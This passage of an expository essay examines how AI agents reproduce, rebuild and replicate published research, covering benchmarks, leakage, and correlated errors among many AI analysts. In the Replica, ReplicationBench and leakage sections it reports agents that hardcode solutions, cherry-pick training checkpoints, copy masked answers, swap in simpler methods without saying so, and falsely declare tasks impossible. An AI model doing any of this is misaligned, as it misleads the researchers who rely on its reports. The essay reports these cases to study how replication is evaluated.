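A flag can also be a false alarm. Schwartz and colleagues treat reproduction partly as a check on whether their workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, so a discrepancy may only mean that the workflow misinterpreted the code. They also say the computing is less complete for the appendices than for the articles. Even a faithful rerun can produce different numbers if the analysis involves random draws or the authors changed the package after publication.

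Human checkers raise false alarms too. When Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021) repeated the analyses in 25 psychology articles, they initially found that 16 had at least one number off by more than 10%. Six of those 16 proved reproducible once the original authors helped. Authors are unlikely to answer queries about 3,460 articles at once, so a large automated project will probably leave many such cases unresolved.

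Most genuine problems are also too small to overturn a finding. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes results from a review by *The Economist* and the research-checking firm Refine of 100 papers recently accepted by the top five economics journals. Refine used several AI models, and a human reviewer looked for serious errors. They flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. This was a review, not a rerun of the papers' code, but it shows that flagged issues can far outnumber papers with grave errors.

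A discrepancy refutes a finding only if it is real and changes the estimate behind the finding enough to matter. The figure of 3,460 therefore indicates where to check further, but is weak evidence of how many findings are false. Automated checkers also make errors, and *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) sets out to measure how often.

### Removing one unit of data

Once the code runs, an AI analyst can rerun it on slightly altered data. Schwartz and colleagues did this for 1,908 articles, using a method that Giordano and coauthors had demonstrated on nine. In 963 of the articles, about half, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. An estimate of 4, for example, would have become negative or larger than 8.

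This result is more worrying than the number of discrepancies because it concerns how much an estimate depends on a tiny part of the data. But it is easy to read too much into it, because an article reports many estimates, and those close to zero can easily change by a large percentage.

Suppose a researcher averages a measurement over 100 people, and the average has a standard error of 1. Removing someone 2.5 standard deviations above the average lowers it by about 0.25. That would change an average of 3 by 8%. It would change an average of 0.2 by more than 100%, but that average was already statistically indistinguishable from zero. For a statistically significant estimate to change by 100%, a single unit has to move it by about two standard errors or more, which would be a serious problem. The 963 articles may include changes to both significant and insignificant estimates, so a more useful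 count would cover only the main estimate in each article.

Some estimates in Rueda's paper depend much more on a single municipality than others. Xu and Yang reran eight versions of the analysis, leaving out one municipality at a time. The most stable estimate, based on 4,352 observations, never changed by more than 2%. Another, based on 296 observations, went from −5.6 to −2.0 when one municipality was left out, though the full-sample estimate was not statistically significant either.

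### Starting from final data or from raw data

The success of a rerun also depends on which of the authors' files it starts from. The Institute for Replication, which arranges checks of published research, tested this with the journal *Psychological Science*. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* that 67 teams checked 64 articles from 2024 and 2025, about 44% of those eligible.

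When teams started from the authors' final dataset, 58.2% of the articles were fully reproducible and 9.0% were not reproducible at all. When they started from the raw data, 28.4% were fully reproducible and 37.3% were not reproducible at all.

Much of the gap comes from missing files. The final dataset was fully available for 74.6% of the articles, but the raw data and the cleaning scripts were each fully available for only 46.3%. The table shows these percentages as counts out of 67 reports, alongside the political science results. The last column gives upper limits for psychology because some teams may have succeeded without all the data.

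| Project and starting point | Fully reproducible, all papers | Fully reproducible, papers with data available |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Yang, deposited files | 67% (weighted) | 94% (237 of 251) |
| *Psychological Science*, final data | 58% (39 of 67) | At most 78% (39 of 50) |
| *Psychological Science*, raw data | 28% (19 of 67) | At most 61% (19 of 31) |

If every success did involve complete data, the gap between final and raw data falls from 30 points to 17 when only papers with complete data are counted. Missing files would then explain a good part of the gap, and the rest would reflect the difficulty of repeating the early steps, in which researchers clean the data, exclude participants and construct variables. These steps seemed to produce much of the disagreement among the 146 teams that studied DACA.

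Xu and Yang's 94% is more comparable to the figure for final data than to the one for raw data, because their system starts from whatever the authors deposited. In the project on 110 economics and political science articles, Brodeur found that nearly all packages contained cleaned data, but only about 30% also contained the raw data and the cleaning code. An automated rerun will therefore often begin after the original researchers have made many of the important decisions. The table is also not a reliable comparison of AI and human analysts, because the fields, years and match criteria all differ.

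Packages with clear instructions were fully reproducible more often. The psychology teams judged that 16 of the 67 packages had a clear README, the file that explains how to use a package. Of those 16, 14 were fully reproducible from final data, compared with about half of the others. Brodeur and colleagues caution that the groups are small and that a clear README may simply be a sign of a well-organised author.

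### What a successful rerun establishes

A successful rerun shows that the published numbers follow from the deposited files, and that those files are complete enough for someone else to use. It can succeed even if there are errors in the data, the code or the interpretation.

The psychology teams ran the code and also looked for errors, and they found coding errors in 43.3% of the articles. When reporting errors are included, 63% had at least one problem. Most of these problems were minor, but in about a quarter of all articles a problem could have affected the estimates, their significance or their interpretation. A system that only compared the output with the printed tables could have passed many of these articles.

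Rerunning the code is even less able to test the research design. Rueda's study relies on an instrumental variable, which shifts the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. The supposed cause was the average size of polling stations, and the instrument was the maximum size that the election authorities allowed. If that maximum affected vote buying by some other route, the estimate could be badly wrong. Xu and Yang's system reproduced all eight versions of the instrumental variable analysis exactly, but as they point out, no test on the data can directly confirm that there is no other route when there is only one instrument.

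Reruns are worth doing because they take little time and other checks depend on them. Xu and Yang's system took a median of less than ten minutes for papers it could run, so a journal could check every article it accepts. Brodeur and colleagues want journals to request the replication package while authors are still revising, because the errors their teams found had already been published. Once an AI analyst has the code running, it can also read the code for mistakes that comparing the numbers would not reveal.

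Working code also lets researchers test how a result changes under different data or assumptions. Schwartz and colleagues could test for influential units only because their workflow could repeat the original calculations. The workflow also made a calculation more than ten times faster in 496 articles, with similar or better accuracy, which makes it more practical to try many alternative assumptions. In 923 articles, it developed a new analysis that fitted the authors' goals and assumptions.

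Reruns may have been most informative so far when used to look for problems across many papers at once. Xu and Yang reran 92 studies that used instrumental variables, supplying the 12 missing packages from their own archive, and reproduced the benchmark estimates exactly. They then compared 215 of the instrumental variable estimates with ordinary regressions on the same data, and found that the former were typically three times as large. The gap was wider for weaker instruments in observational studies, but not in experiments, where researchers assign the instrument at random. We would expect this pattern if many of the observational instruments affected the outcome other than through the treatment being studied. An earlier version of this comparison, on 67 papers, took about four years by hand, while the automated one took days.

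## Rebuilding tables and figures from the paper alone

A rebuild can expose coding mistakes that a rerun would repeat, but it can fail just because the paper's description is incomplete or the AI analyst misreads it.

Kohler and colleagues measured how often rebuilds succeed on papers that human checkers had already reproduced perfectly. They found 59 such papers among 109 in the Institute for Replication's database, then removed those with no usable data or no readable tables. That left 48 papers in economics and political science, containing 222 tables and 5,149 regression coefficients. Because the original code was known to produce the published results, a mismatch would nearly always come from the paper's description, missing data or the AI, not from a misprint.

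### From the paper to a blank table

The system extracts the methods, blanks out the results, and has an isolated agent write new code to fill in the tables. The model that extracts the methods must leave out all results and conclusions, and an automatic check looks for stray digits in its table descriptions. Another model reads the published tables from images of the pages. When the researchers checked 24 tables by hand, they found that this model had copied every upright table perfectly but sometimes got the second or third decimal wrong in tables printed sideways or across several pages. About 8% of all tables dropped out because of extraction problems.

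Kohler and colleagues tested seven agents, each combining a language model with a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and edit files. The original code averaged about 5,600 lines per paper, mostly in the statistics languages Stata and R. The agents wrote theirs in Python, so they could not reproduce a memorised script word for word.

The system grades each number from A to E, or F if it is missing, then averages the grades for each table, leaving out the Fs. Averaging can hide an important failure. A table with four As and one E gets a B, even if the E is for the coefficient the paper is about.

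### How often the numbers matched

The best agent, GPT-5.4 in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, matched the published sign for 91% of the coefficients it produced. The top three agents ranged from about 85% to 91%, and the worst matched 75%. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right 68% of the time, so these rates are less impressive than they look.

The best agent also put over 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 original standard errors of the published value. This figure and its sign agreement both leave out the 14% of coefficients that the agent failed to produce. If those count as failures, its sign agreement falls to about 78% and the share within 1.96 standard errors to about 70%.

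The 1.96 threshold is also too loose for judging a rebuild. It suits a comparison between two samples, which differ by chance, but a rebuild uses the same data and should give almost exactly the same number. Suppose a paper reports a coefficient of 3 with a standard error of 1. A rebuilt coefficient of 1.1 would count as a match, although it is just over a third of the original and would not be statistically significant with the same standard error. Of the coefficients that the strongest agents produced, just over 40% matched the originals exactly after rounding. No agent earned an A on more than about a quarter of its tables.

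Some of the failures were probably scoring errors. The researchers looked informally at the largest misses and concluded that most were differences in units, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the dataset. A human reader would count these as matches.

Variation between repeated runs is a bigger problem for anyone using a rebuild to judge a paper. Two of the agents rebuilt 20 of the papers three times each. Table grades were fairly stable, with more than 80% of tables varying by at most one grade. But in 25–32% of cases, the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 original standard errors between two runs of the same agent. A single failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with the paper.

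Extra effort may help. The best agent made more than twice as many tool calls as the others. Across all agents, each doubling of the text an agent generated on a paper was associated with a grade 0.17 points higher on a five-point scale. But this association shrinks to a marginal 0.10 points after controlling for which agent did the work.

### Vague papers and agent mistakes

An agent compared the original code with the rebuilt code and attributed the largest share of discrepancies to the papers, which omitted or contradicted something the original code did. Mistakes by the rebuilding agents came second. The rest came from missing data, errors in extracting the methods, and causes the agent could not identify.

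Many of the omissions were small. In one dataset, the codes A4 and A5 identified Democratic supporters, but the paper omitted this. Claude Code, the scaffold that ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, assumed the codes were A1 and A2, and its table got a D. The best agent guessed correctly and got a B. Another paper omitted which of several F-statistics it reported. One agent used its software's default, while the other worked out the right one.

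It is uncertain exactly how many discrepancies come from vague papers and how many from agent mistakes. Kohler and colleagues had Claude judge the causes of 334 discrepancies that GPT-5.4 had already judged. GPT-5.4 attributed 33% of them to the rebuilding agent, and Claude attributed 45%. For the best agent, the figures were 16% and 20%. Human checkers reviewed 53 discrepancies from four papers and confirmed that 49 were real. Of those 49, they agreed with the stated cause in 33, were unsure about it in ten and rejected it in six. A second person reviewed 27 of the cases, and the two reviewers agreed on whether the stated cause was right in only 13.

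There may be no correct way to divide the blame for failures between papers and agents. A vague sentence causes a discrepancy only when the agent guesses wrong, so the number of failures blamed on papers falls as agents improve, even though the papers are no clearer. To measure how vague a paper is, it would be better to have several analysts rebuild the same table and see where their choices differ, though agents built on the same model may make the same guess.

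A mismatch caused by a missing code for "Democrat" is not evidence for or against the finding. It is more worrying if two sensible readings of a description give coefficients with opposite signs, because the result then depends on a choice the authors did not report.

Kohler and colleagues suggest treating the code as the authoritative record of what the authors did, and the paper as the explanation of why. That is sensible for reproducing numbers, but it can let a programming mistake pass as a gap in the documentation. If the authors write that they excluded people under 18 but their code excludes people under 81, the finding rests on an error even though the code accurately records what they did. The category for discrepancies between paper and code includes both harmless omissions and mistakes like this, so someone has to read the cases to tell them apart.

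### Comparing figures

Figures are harder to check than tables. Xu and Yang's rerun system skips them. It requires results to match to the last printed decimal, which would not work for most figures because line charts rarely include the plotted values as numbers.

Kohler and colleagues' system can rebuild figures, but the researchers leave figures out of their core analysis. For each figure, a model describes the axes and layout without mentioning the results and writes a short plotting program. The agent then works out the data to plot. Finally, a model that can read images compares the rebuilt figure with the original and grades the match on a scale that starts at "visually indistinguishable". The researchers doubt that such models can do this fairly and consistently, so they report no success rate for figures. They show one example, from a paper on racial diversity in workplaces and white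 public opinion, in which the rebuilt figure captures the main trends but differs visibly in places.

Better image-reading models would solve only part of the problem, because visual similarity is a poor test of whether two figures match. On an axis from 0 to 100, a line that rises from 50 to 53 looks much like one that rises from 50 to 51, although the first increase is three times as large. Stretching an axis can also make identical data look different. Where the original code is available, an AI analyst could instead save the numbers that the code sends to its plotting command and compare those.

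### Training an agent on hidden figures

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, August 2026) introduced Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, an agent receives a paper with one results figure cut out. It has one hour to run the experiment and draw the figure, using a seventh of a powerful graphics chip. The researchers, at the company Inherent, used a model to judge the figures because they needed a score to train on.

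The researchers used 242 of the tasks to train Faraday, a fairly small language model that plans the work and delegates the programming to GPT-5.5. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that scored well across the model's many attempts. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks from papers outside its training set.

Claude Opus 4.7 first writes a scoring rubric for each task without seeing the published figure, so that the rubric focuses on the paper's claims and not on details such as axis ranges. GPT-5.5 then has ten minutes to inspect the agent's code, log and plot alongside the published figure. It gives marks from 0 to 1 for visual similarity, support for the claim, faithfulness to the method, effort and integrity, and the overall score is the average of the five.

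It helps to read the code as well as look at the plot, because an agent can produce the right plot without testing anything. One task involved an AI system that learns skills by exploring the game Minecraft and then applies them to new problems. Claude's best attempt supplied a ready-made library of skills that included the solutions, so the system didn't have to transfer anything it had learned. In another task, a neural network had to learn precise timing. GPT-5.5 steered it towards the right behaviour, then picked a point in training when it happened to show the desired result.

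The judge agrees only loosely with human experts. Falck and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of 0.19 between them, which means that the judge and the experts ordered about 60% of pairs the same way. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings that agree on half of all pairs. The tasks were chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed about them, and the experts agreed with one another on only about 65% of pairs, so judging a replication is evidently hard for people too. The judge was much more consistent with itself, at about 83%, but this doesn't show that its judgments are accurate.

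### A good score from a smaller experiment

Many of the original experiments would take far longer than an hour, so Replica lets an agent run them with a smaller model, less training or fewer repetitions. The instructions penalise it for shrinking an experiment that would have fitted within the hour.

A high score on a smaller experiment does not necessarily mean the claim held up. One rubric is for a paper that found that a modified neural network learns timing tasks from fewer examples than the standard version. A figure that shows this advantage earns full marks for supporting the claim. A figure in which the result diverged because of the reduced scale can also earn full marks, provided that it shows the comparison and the agent states the caveat clearly. This is a good rule for training because it gives the agent less reason to fake the expected result, but it also means that full marks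 are not evidence about the claim.

Averaging the scores weakens the connection further. An agent with full marks for method, effort and integrity, 0.7 for visual similarity and 0.3 for supporting the claim would score 0.8 overall. To judge whether the finding held up, a reader needs the 0.3 for supporting the claim and a description of the result, not the average.

Even when a smaller experiment reproduces the claim, it is usually weaker evidence than a full one. Suppose a paper claims that method A beats method B by 2 points, and that each method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2. With one run of each, A comes out ahead 76% of the time if the advantage is real and 50% of the time if there is none. A win for A is then only 1.5 times as likely if the advantage is real, and a win for B is only about twice as likely if there is none. Using fewer runs mainly weakens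 the experiment's ability to show that the claim is wrong. With ten runs of each, B would have the higher average only about 1% of the time if the claim were true, so a win for B would be about 40 times as likely if there were no advantage.

One thing Faraday does better is repeat experiments. In a task on predicting the forces on atoms, it repeated the experiment five times at each training set size and reported the spread, while GPT-5.5, in its best attempt, ran the experiment once at each size.

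Some claims are about scale itself. If a paper reports that an ability appears only in very large models, finding the ability in a small model would contradict the claim, while not finding it is consistent with the claim. In other papers, the mechanism should work at any size, and a smaller experiment with different data can show that the finding is more general than the original experiment showed. An agent should therefore state which property of the original experiment the smaller one preserves and what result would have counted against the claim.

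Falck and colleagues acknowledge that Replica was not built to detect false findings. They chose well-known, highly cited papers, and say that a larger collection would need judges that can recognise when a result does not replicate. Until then, training on these tasks rewards an agent for reaching the published answer, which could teach a bad habit to an AI analyst whose job is to check that answer.

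The researchers have already made tasks that could test for this habit. To see whether Faraday could handle unfamiliar work, they had a model write 20 altered tasks based on ten papers. Half of the tasks changed the paper's claim, usually by reversing it, and rewrote the text and figure to fit. For example, the altered version of one famous paper concludes that a correction step in a training method is unnecessary, whereas the original paper reports that it matters. Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 tasks, but the researchers caution that they never validated the judge on invented papers.

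Comparing the real and reversed versions of the same task would be more useful. The two versions can't both be right about the same experiment, so an honest agent should support one and not the other. If it "replicated" both equally often, its successes would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Who sets the targets

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) contains 111 tasks from 20 astrophysics papers, whose original authors helped to decide what would count as success. Most of the tasks come from one of the paper's authors, and each requires the agent to produce one or more numbers. An easy task, such as counting the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, takes an expert a few minutes, while the hardest would take several weeks. The original authors also set a tolerance for each number, to allow for differences between equally correct methods, and an agent gets credit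 only if every number in the task falls within its tolerance.

This is a strict test, and the best of seven models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22%. It scored 39% when only its best attempts counted, so it could do many tasks only some of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are probably well out of date, but the kinds of failure are still worth knowing. Agents often gave up early and wrongly declared a task impossible, or replaced the required method with a simpler one without saying so. Experts in the field could spot such substitutions, but Ye and colleagues warn that other people might not.

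At the other extreme, an agent can choose its own targets. One workflow for machine learning papers requires a coding agent to list the claims it will replicate, save its evidence for each one and pass a series of checks before declaring the work complete. Across twelve runs on four papers, the agents matched all 158 targets they had recorded. But runs on the same paper differed in how the agent divided the paper into targets, what rules it applied for accepting evidence and how close its results came to the published numbers.

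The perfect record therefore mainly shows that the agents finished the procedure. We should expect a 100% match rate when an analyst can keep replacing intermediate results and also decides what counts as a match. The rate would be more informative if someone else had fixed the targets and tolerances beforehand. The saved evidence is still useful, because a reader can inspect it instead of relying on the agent's final message.

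### How the answer can leak

Leakage can inflate any of these results, most obviously when the agent can see the published numbers. Ye and colleagues normally mask those numbers in the manuscript. When they left them in, some agents copied the answers despite instructions not to, often after several failed attempts to compute them, which raised their scores by 15–20% or more.

When only the numbers in a paper are masked, an agent can still find the conclusion in the text. An agent working on a Replica task can read which method is supposed to perform best, and the instructions let it use the text to check and improve its plot. Kohler and colleagues also remove the conclusions, which is safer because an agent that doesn't know whether a coefficient should be positive cannot keep adjusting the sample until it is positive.

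Agents can also find the answer online or elsewhere on the computer. In Kohler and colleagues' system, the original paper and code were on the same machine as the agent, outside the folder it was allowed to use. An automatic scan therefore listed every file path and web address in the agent's log, and a language model reviewed the log for anything the scan had missed. The model raised too many alarms, so the researchers inspected the serious ones by hand and repeated any run in which they found a breach. Replica agents can use the internet freely but may not download the original paper or code written for it, and the judge can read their logs for violations.

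A separate audit looked for numbers that agents had typed into their programs without computing them. Of 335 runs, 42 were not entirely clean. Those runs had an average grade of 2.55, against 3.03 for the clean ones, so typed-in numbers probably did not inflate the overall results. But the audit can't detect an agent that remembers a published coefficient and tries one sample after another until its estimate is close to that number.

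Memory is the hardest shortcut to rule out, because the language model may have seen the paper in training. Ye and colleagues tested for this by removing the tools that run code and having the models guess. The models got at most about 8% of the answers right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 5%, compared with its normal score of 22%, so memory and lucky guesses could explain some of its successes but probably not most of them. The researchers caution that the guessing rate is not a strict upper limit on how much memory helps. An agent might fail to recall a number when asked directly, yet recognise it when a calculation comes close.

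Another test compares papers published before and after the model's training data ends. Kohler and colleagues had two agents rebuild five *Economic Journal* papers from before August 2025 and five from after. They found no significant difference, and the agents did slightly better on the newer papers. This is reassuring, but with only ten papers, the two groups would have to differ by about one and a half grades to reach significance, assuming grades vary between papers with a standard deviation of one grade. Economists also often circulate working papers years before a journal publishes them, so an earlier version of a paper published after the cutoff may have been in the training data.

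In Replica, by contrast, every agent did worse on more recent papers. Falck and colleagues suggest that the training data contain less about these papers, but also that recent experiments need more computing power and are harder to scale down. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the trend alone. Falck and colleagues are less concerned about this leakage because they want to study how an agent carries out a replication, and no model has seen a record of how the original authors did their work. That defence is fair if the aim is to train a better researcher, but less convincing if someone wants to use the agent's result as independent support for the paper.

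### Results that nobody has published

A comparison by publication date also fails if the model learned about a result before publication. A dispute over a biological discovery in September 2026 shows how this might happen. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude agents had found a new group of enzymes that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. About 950 agents had searched a huge DNA database, according to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026). The enzymes' function is still unknown.

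The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that, within days, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen objected that the discovery matched his team's work and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. The scientist, Mario Rodriguez Mestre, a biologist who had studied the enzymes for four years, had often used Claude in this research and suspected that the model had benefited from the team's findings, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). Anthropic's original announcement said that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

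The two discoveries could match under either explanation, so the match does not settle the dispute. Claude might have learned about the enzymes from the team's conversations, if Anthropic trained it on those conversations. But two groups searching similar DNA data could also find the same enzymes independently. Training records would be better evidence, since a model whose training ended before the team shared its findings could not have learned them that way. The agents' logs could also help by showing whether the agents found the enzymes through a broad search or looked for them from the start.

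Leakage would mean that Claude's result did not independently confirm Mestre's, though laboratory work could still establish that the enzymes are real. The same applies when an AI analyst rebuilds a table from a paper whose authors used the same model to clean their data, write their code or edit their drafts. They may have given the model the answer months before the paper appeared, and tests based on publication dates would not reveal this.

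## Many AI analysts on one question

A single AI analyst's replication may succeed or fail because of one choice that another analyst would have made differently. Giving many analysts the same data and question shows how much such choices matter, and researchers first tried this with people. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams to use the same soccer records to determine whether referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. In 2022, Nate Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams test one hypothesis about immigration and social policy, and the teams disagreed even about the sign of the effect. The teams' observable characteristics explained only 4% of the variation in their results, according to *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026).

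Albert Menkveld and colleagues published a larger exercise in finance in 2024. They gave 164 teams a record of 720 million trades in European share-index futures and six hypotheses to test. The middle half of the teams' estimates spanned a range about as wide as one team's standard error. They called this variation between teams "nonstandard errors". If the estimates are roughly normal, a margin of error that covers both sampling error and the variation between teams would be about a quarter wider than the usual one.

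These projects each used one dataset, which might have been unusually open to interpretation. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covered 100 published studies, with at least five independent reanalyses of one claim from each. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect. That is a strict tolerance, but the reanalysts used the original data.

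### 150 agents and one stock fund

Gao and Xiao repeated Menkveld's design with 150 Claude agents, 100 running the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. The data covered every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, about 7 billion rows in all. Each agent had to estimate the yearly change in six features of the market, including trading volume, volatility and efficiency. The agents worked in sealed containers because some agents had copied others' output in trial runs without them. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas Menkveld's teams put in roughly 27 person-years.

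The interquartile range, which is the span of the middle half of the estimates, was smallest for the quoted spread, at 0.43% a year, and largest for trading volume, at 10.69% a year. All 150 agents found that the quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, had narrowed. For trading volume, 90 agents measured dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. That choice explained 95% of the variance between agents. Within each group the interquartile range was 0.25% or less, and all 150 estimates were statistically significant.

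Both groups were right, because the fund's price had risen so much that fewer shares were worth more dollars. The agents had disagreed because the question, "Did daily trading volume change over time?", has one answer for shares and another for dollars. A more precise question would have removed nearly all of the spread.

The results on market efficiency are harder to explain away. If prices are efficient, past returns should not predict future ones, so many agents measured the correlation between successive returns. The median trend was +1.6% a year among agents that used the absolute size of the correlation and −0.6% among those that kept its sign. The absolute version arguably fits the question better, since a correlation in either direction makes prices predictable. But a reader who saw only "return autocorrelation" in a report would not know which version the agent had used.

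Gao and Xiao then tested whether feedback would bring the agents' estimates closer together. Two AI reviewers wrote criticisms of each report, and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis, and slightly more estimates moved away from the median than towards it.

In a final round, each agent read the five top-rated reports and revised again. The interquartile range fell by 98% for the quoted spread and by 80% for price impact, which is how far prices move in response to trades. Changes in how the agents measured volume suggest that much of this agreement was imitation. Of the five top reports, two measured volume in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. Gao and Xiao found that after reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares,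 and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Agents that had weighed the two measures would hardly have switched in both directions like this. The instruction to submit "another revised version" may have encouraged some of the switching. Whatever the cause, the later agreement adds little evidence, because all the agents had read the same five reports.

### Comparing AI analysts with human teams

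Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave the original finance task to 158 runs of GPT-5.2. The trading data were confidential, so the model wrote its code from a description of the dataset and the researchers ran it. Every run whose choices they tabulated estimated change by fitting a straight-line trend. About 36% of the human teams did so, while nearly 60% averaged the relative changes from one period to the next. None of the runs removed or capped outliers, whereas about a third of the human teams did.

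All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents also fitted a trend over time, possibly because they were asked for an average change per year.

The AI runs used fewer methods than the human teams, but their estimates were clearly closer together on only three of the six hypotheses. For the share of trading done on behalf of clients, for example, the interquartile range was 0.1 points for the AI runs and 1.2 for the human teams, with similar medians. The AI estimates were about as spread out as the human ones on two hypotheses and more spread out on one. The human methods were not always better. Some teams averaged daily changes and compounded them over a year, which can badly bias the trend. Huang and colleagues count avoiding this as a point in the AI's favour.

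Other comparisons give mixed results. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents working on a question about immigration and social policy explored up to three times as many specifications (complete sets of analysis choices) as human researchers, and mostly agreed with them on the size of the effects. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reports that 76% of human analyses and 86% of AI analyses of Silberzahn's soccer data found bias. The AI conclusions fell into two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human conclusions were spread more evenly. How much AI analysts vary evidently depends on the model and the task.

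An AI analyst's conclusion also depends on its instructions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* describes 4,946 runs by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, who used four models on three datasets, including the soccer records. Some agents received neutral instructions. Others were told that the hypothesis was probably false, or probably true, and others were told to search for whatever analysis supported it most strongly. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when agents were told to search for support than when they were told the hypothesis was probably false. Telling agents what to expect, without asking them to search for support, made only a modest difference.

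An AI auditor read the full log of each run and passed 67% of the runs. It rejected 57% of those with the most aggressive instructions and 21% of those with the sceptical ones. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it. A statement that "80% of AI analysts support the claim" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact instructions and how many runs were discarded.

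### What agreement among copies is worth

Suppose ten AI analysts estimate an effect separately and their results agree. If they all run on the same model, they may share a habit that is wrong for this dataset, such as always fitting a straight line. Adding more copies will average out their individual errors but not the error they share.

The effective number of independent opinions measures how much this matters:

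effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of analysts and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. A ρ of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that they always make the same error. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. If ρ is 0.6, then 60% of each analyst's error variance is common to all of them, and averaging does not reduce it. The other 40% is individual, and averaging ten analysts divides it by ten. The error variance of the average is therefore 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 times that of a single analyst, the same as for about 1.6 independent analysts (1/0.64). The formula gives the same answer, since 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10/6.4, or about 1.6.

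Adding analysts soon stops helping. With the same ρ, 150 analysts provide as much evidence as 1.66 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves that no number of analysts can provide more evidence than 1/ρ, or 1.67, independent ones.

The same problem limits how far unanimous approval should raise belief in a finding. Suppose that AI analysts always approve a true finding. If a finding is false, there is a 20% chance that it has a flaw the model cannot detect, and every copy approves it. Otherwise, each copy has a separate 10% chance of approving it by mistake. One copy therefore approves a false finding 28% of the time, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.28, or about 3.6. Approval by ten copies has a ratio of only about 5, because all ten still miss the flaw 20% of the time. If the ten copies erred independently, each with a 28% chance, the ratio would be over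 300,000. The correlation between the copies' errors in this example is 0.64, close to the 0.6 used above.

Nobody has yet established a typical ρ for AI analysts that replicate research, but several projects have measured it on simpler tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judged the logical relationship between pairs of sentences, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have agreed on a wrong answer. Some sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some "errors"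 may have been reasonable readings.

Using models from different companies usually makes their errors less correlated, but not independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

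*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations (0.74 to 0.82) between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because when something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction, even if they reasoned differently.

Measuring ρ requires many questions with known answers, because ten matching answers to one question look the same whether they are all right or all share a mistake. The calculation also has to separate cases by their true answer. Otherwise, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains, an accurate model would appear to have highly correlated errors just because it kept giving the right answer.

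Gao and Xiao's fund data show how misleading agreement can be. They gave the same task to 35 OpenAI agents, and 34 measured volume in shares. The interquartile range for volume fell from 10.7% to 1.7% a year. Someone using only these agents could easily have concluded that volume had clearly fallen, without learning that dollar volume had risen. Another 100 of the same agents would probably have made that conclusion look even safer.

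Agreement with the original paper raises a similar problem. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) found that AI reanalyses were closer to the published effects than to human reanalysts' results. The AI may have followed the original methods more faithfully, but it may also share the original researchers' conventions or have had access to the published results through leakage.

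### Ten published papers

Most of the 150 agents kept rediscovering the same few choices, so Gao and Xiao had one agent list the choices and others test them. They applied this multiverse analysis to ten papers, which they do not name, from a leading management journal.

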